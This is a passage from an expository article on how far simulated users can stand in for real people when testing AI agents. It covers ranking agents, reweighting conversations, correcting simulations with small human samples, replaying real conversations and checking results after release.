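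People then read 120 of the conversations to check whether the simulated developer was faithful to the problem report, kept to its goal and respected the limits of its situation. It did all three throughout 97.5% of the conversations, compared with 82.5% without the self-check. This is valuable for a coding benchmark because it means few failures come from a simulated developer who invents requirements. UserLM would probably fail the same check because it often adds demands.

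King and Flanigan present this as a test of whether their simulator can stand in for real users, but it doesn't show that agents fail in the same way with both. They cite a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's work 44% of the time. Many of those users had presumably run the code and seen it break. The simulated developer can't run anything, and the check counts any claim to have done so as an error. A simulated developer that follows its instructions perfectly will therefore rarely show how an agent responds when a user reports that the program still crashes.

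## Which conclusions simulated tests can support

A simulated developer that never reports a crash can still reveal failures in a coding agent. If the agent deletes the wrong file while working with the simulated developer, we know it can make that mistake, but it is much harder to know how often it would do so with real developers. Simulated tests therefore support some claims better than others, and researchers commonly use them to make four.

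| Claim | What it requires of the simulated user |
|---|---|
| This failure can occur | One conversation that a real user could plausibly have |
| Agent A is better than agent B | Errors that affect both agents about equally, or at least differ by less than the true gap |
| The agent fails at this rate | The right overall chance of failure, including failures that consist of losing the user |
| These are the agent's commonest failures | The right frequency of each failure mode relative to the others |

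A simulator can match the true failure rate but get the mix of failures wrong, as earlier examples showed. It can also get only the mix right. If simulated users triggered every failure mode half as often as people do, the failure rate would be half the true one, but each mode's share of failures would be correct. Kantharuban and Mueller argue that a simulator should reproduce both the rate and the mix.

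### The case for simulation as a ranking tool

Comparing two agents requires less realism than estimating a rate, because some errors cancel out. Suppose a simulated test overstates agent A's success by $b_A$ percentage points and agent B's by $b_B$. Then

$$\text{simulated gap} = \text{true gap} + (b_A - b_B)$$

A simulated test that overstates two agents' scores by 14 points each still measures the difference between them correctly. Simulation also lets every agent serve the same users with the same tasks, which removes much of the chance variation that comes from testing agents on different groups of people.

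In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each person in a matching experiment. The simulated users put the models in the same overall order as the people did, and the two groups' estimated strengths of preference correlated at 0.98.

Yet the simulated users were poor at predicting individual people's preferences. The average Kendall's τ between their rankings and those of their human counterparts was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 is what guessing would give. They also favoured whichever model came first in the list, ranking it best 44.9% of the time and the last model 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias affected all four models equally. If one model had always come first, it might well have ranked highest regardless of its quality.

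Rankings are less reliable when the systems are close in quality. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 14 conversational search systems and compared its ranking with one from NIST, the US standards institute. The two rankings put about 82% of pairs in the same order (τ = 0.65). Among the six systems closest in quality, τ fell to 0.33, though it was 0.87 in a similar comparison on the following year's data. *SimEval-IR* (2026) found that the best of ten search systems stayed on top whichever simulator the researchers left out, while those in the middle changed places.

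### Agreement between simulated and human ratings

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers used one of nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document. The workers rated the assistants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each worker, using a profile drawn from that worker's conversation, and rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

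With the best profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, while a human conversation cost more than five dollars.

These correlations cover 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant's conversations about emails. A developer choosing an assistant needs a single score for each assistant. With one score for each of the nine assistants, the correlation was 0.88 for tutoring but only 0.37 for documents. Profiles didn't improve the ranking of tutors either. The correlation without them was 0.97, though with nine assistants this difference could easily be due to chance.

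The simulator may not be the cause of the low figure for documents. Seven of the nine assistants had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, each based on 51 conversations. When two workers used the same assistant on the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point in 42% of pairs. The human ranking of those seven assistants is therefore very uncertain, and even a perfect simulator might not reproduce it. The ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps between ratings, was 0.93, probably because the weakest assistant scored far below the rest in both sets of ratings.

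Developers can therefore use this kind of simulation to reject a bad assistant, but not to choose between several good ones. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to test 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality in document writing, so the order of those 17 means very little.

### Errors that favour one agent

A simulated user's errors don't cancel out when comparing agents if it treats the agents differently. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by telling simulated users to excuse one agent's mistakes and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three existing evaluation methods the researchers adapted detected the bias. Comparing the simulated ranking with one based on real users' reactions did detect it, but a developer who already has a ranking from real users has less need for the simulation.

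An easier way to check a simulated test is to run it on agents whose ranking is already known. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes this method for search systems. The developer of a customer-service agent could similarly make a copy that asks for every piece of identification twice. If the copy scores as well as the original, the test can't support claims about agents that differ in how much they annoy users.

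Training an agent on simulated users can also create an error in the agent's favour. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat. The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

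| Assistant | Score with prompted user | Score with WildChat-trained user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with WildChat-trained user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

In tests with the prompted user, training an assistant with that same simulated user raised its score by 20 points, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. People preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat-trained user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted user 57.3% of the time. A developer who tested only with the prompted user would have seen nearly the same score for both trained assistants (88.5 and 88.7) and missed that people preferred the one trained with the WildChat-trained user.

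Language models assigned the scores, so part of the 20-point gain may come from learning what those models score highly. But the same models scored both assistants during training, and only one assistant improved with human users, so the choice of simulated user mattered. Developers should at least test an agent with simulated users that were not used in its training. In this study, doing so revealed a gap of almost ten points.

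### How a ranking can reverse

Even a simulated user that treats all agents alike can produce the wrong ranking if it is too patient. Suppose agent A asks eight questions and solves 90% of tasks, while agent B asks two and solves 80%. With simulated users that never leave, A wins. If each question keeps 95% of real users, the shares they serve are

$$A: 0.90 \times 0.95^8 \approx 0.60 \qquad B: 0.80 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.72$$

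B now serves 12 more users in every 100. Rankings do sometimes reverse. On Pittsburgh's bus information phone line, the best system in the controlled test lost its lead with the public. Five AI tutors kept the same ranking with simulated disengaged students, but this is weaker evidence that rankings are stable, because those students couldn't leave.

The two agents tie when the share $r$ of users who stay after each question satisfies $0.90\,r^8 = 0.80\,r^2$, which gives $r \approx 0.98$. A is therefore better only if each question drives away fewer than about 2% of users. A developer who doesn't know the exact percentage could still use a rough estimate from a similar service to judge whether it is likely to be above or below 2%.

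The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of failure is, which a single success rate doesn't reflect. A loses about 34% of users and gets the task wrong for 7%, while B loses 10% and gets it wrong for 18%. If a wrong result costs the shop more than about twice as much as a lost customer, A is the better agent after all.

### Reweighting simulated conversations

If simulated users behave in the same ways as people but in different proportions, a tester can correct for the difference afterwards. Each conversation gets a weight based on how common its behaviour $b$ is among people relative to the simulation:

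$$w(b) = \frac{P_{\text{people}}(b)}{P_{\text{sim}}(b)}$$

Suppose 80% of simulated users give every detail in their first message, but only 30% of people do. With both simulated users and people, the agent fails 10% of those who give every detail at once and 40% of those who don't. The failure rate is therefore 16% with simulated users and 31% with people. To match the mix among people, each simulated user who gives every detail at once is given a weight of 0.375 (30/80), and each of the others a weight of 3.5 (70/20). The weighted failure rate is 31%, the same as with people.

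The correction reduces precision, because a few conversations count for a lot. In this example, 1,000 simulated conversations are only as informative as about 390 unweighted ones. Weighting whole conversations turn by turn reduces precision much more, because the weights multiply. If a user's behaviour is 1.5 times as common among people as among simulated users at each of eight turns, that conversation gets a weight of about 26. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies a related method to logged conversations, reweighting the coach's choices instead of the users' behaviour. Its estimates cover one turn at a time, not long-run results.

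Reweighting also assumes that the agent fails as often with a simulated user as with a person who behaves the same way. A simulated user that reveals details gradually may still write much clearer messages than a person who does the same, and the weights won't correct for that difference.

The method fails when real users do something that simulated users never do. Suppose 10% of real users leave after a repeated question, but no simulated users do. The formula then divides by zero because the simulation has no such conversations to reweight. If 31% of the other 90% of conversations fail and every early departure counts as a failure, the true failure rate is about 38% ($0.9 \times 0.31 + 0.1$). A tester who reweights only the behaviours that appear in the simulation will still report 31%.

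Weighting simulated conversations to represent real ones requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every behaviour seen in people must have some chance of occurring in the simulation. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and British immigration, but simulated users did not, so no weighting of the simulated conversations could show how the models handled those subjects.

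### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Another approach is to have people attempt some of the tasks and use the results to correct the simulation. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain several versions for social science experiments. One of them, prediction-powered inference, can be applied to an agent's failure rate like this:

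$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} - \lambda\,(\bar{S}_{\text{same}} - \bar{S}_{\text{large}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the failure rate with people on a small set of tasks, $\bar{S}_{\text{same}}$ is the rate with simulated users on those tasks, and $\bar{S}_{\text{large}}$ is the simulated rate on a much larger set. The tester chooses $\lambda$, the weight given to the simulation, to make the estimate as precise as possible.

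Suppose the agent fails with 36% of people and 22% of simulated users on the same 100 tasks, and with 25% of simulated users on 2,000 other tasks. The 100 tasks seem to be a little easier than usual, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate of the agent's failure rate with people rises from 36% to 39%. If both sets of tasks come from the same population, this estimate is unbiased even when simulated users are far too easy to serve.

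The method also works where reweighting fails. If simulated users never leave, both simulated rates for "user lost to delay" are zero. The estimate is then the rate among people, so the simulation doesn't hide this failure mode, though it adds no information about it.

However, the gain is usually small. If human and simulated outcomes on the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, a very large simulation makes $n$ human conversations as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$. In *SimulatorArena*, the correlation between ratings of individual conversations was about 0.40 for both tasks, so 100 human conversations would be as informative as about 119. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar result in a study of moral dilemmas, where 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human decisions as informative as at most 11,275. They ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias would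 be just as happy using that data alone.

The human sample is useful to a developer mostly because it shows how large the simulation's bias is. But correcting for that bias only brings the simulated results closer to how the people in the sample behave. If they are paid participants who stay for the money, the corrected figure will still miss customers who would have left. The bias may also change with the agent, so a correction from last year's version may not fit this year's.

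### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid simulating the user by having a new model write the next reply in real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their forecasts of how often it would misbehave before looking at the real rates, then ran the same checks on real conversations after release.

Replay can support claims about how often failures occur because it keeps users' requests in their natural proportions. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not a failure rate of 10% from one of 12%. The forecasts apply only to the kind of conversation replayed, and Williams and colleagues left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

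AI companies usually can't share private conversations with outsiders, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues also replayed public WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying public conversations can therefore give outsiders at least a rough check.

A fixed history can't show how the user would react to the new model's reply. If the model asks for the order number a third time, the test can record the repeated question but not whether the customer would leave. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they measured misbehaviour in replies, not whether users left.

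The replayed history also depends on the older model that generated its replies. If that model drove impatient users away at turn 3, every conversation replayed from turn 6 comes from a more patient user. A new model that asks better questions would have led to a different conversation by turn 6, and the replay doesn't test that conversation.

Replayed histories can also influence the new model's replies. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use tools, warns that a history of correct actions can act as examples and inflate scores on later turns. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when the earlier replies were well written and below it when they were poor, although the user's messages were the same. Replay can therefore misrank models even when every user message is real.

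### Checking the claims after release

Only real use can show how many customers an agent loses. The strongest method is to assign users at random to the old or new agent. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) calls such experiments the "decision standard" and checks measurements made before launch against the experiments' results. If agents A and B really served 60% and 72% of users, an experiment with about 240 users per agent would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

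Comparing this month's agent with last month's is much less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a model was in service than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A developer could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the new agent.

Monitoring can also supply numbers that the simulation lacks, such as the share of users who leave after each question. A developer can use these in the next simulated test, but should keep checking them, because users' patience may change when the agent changes.
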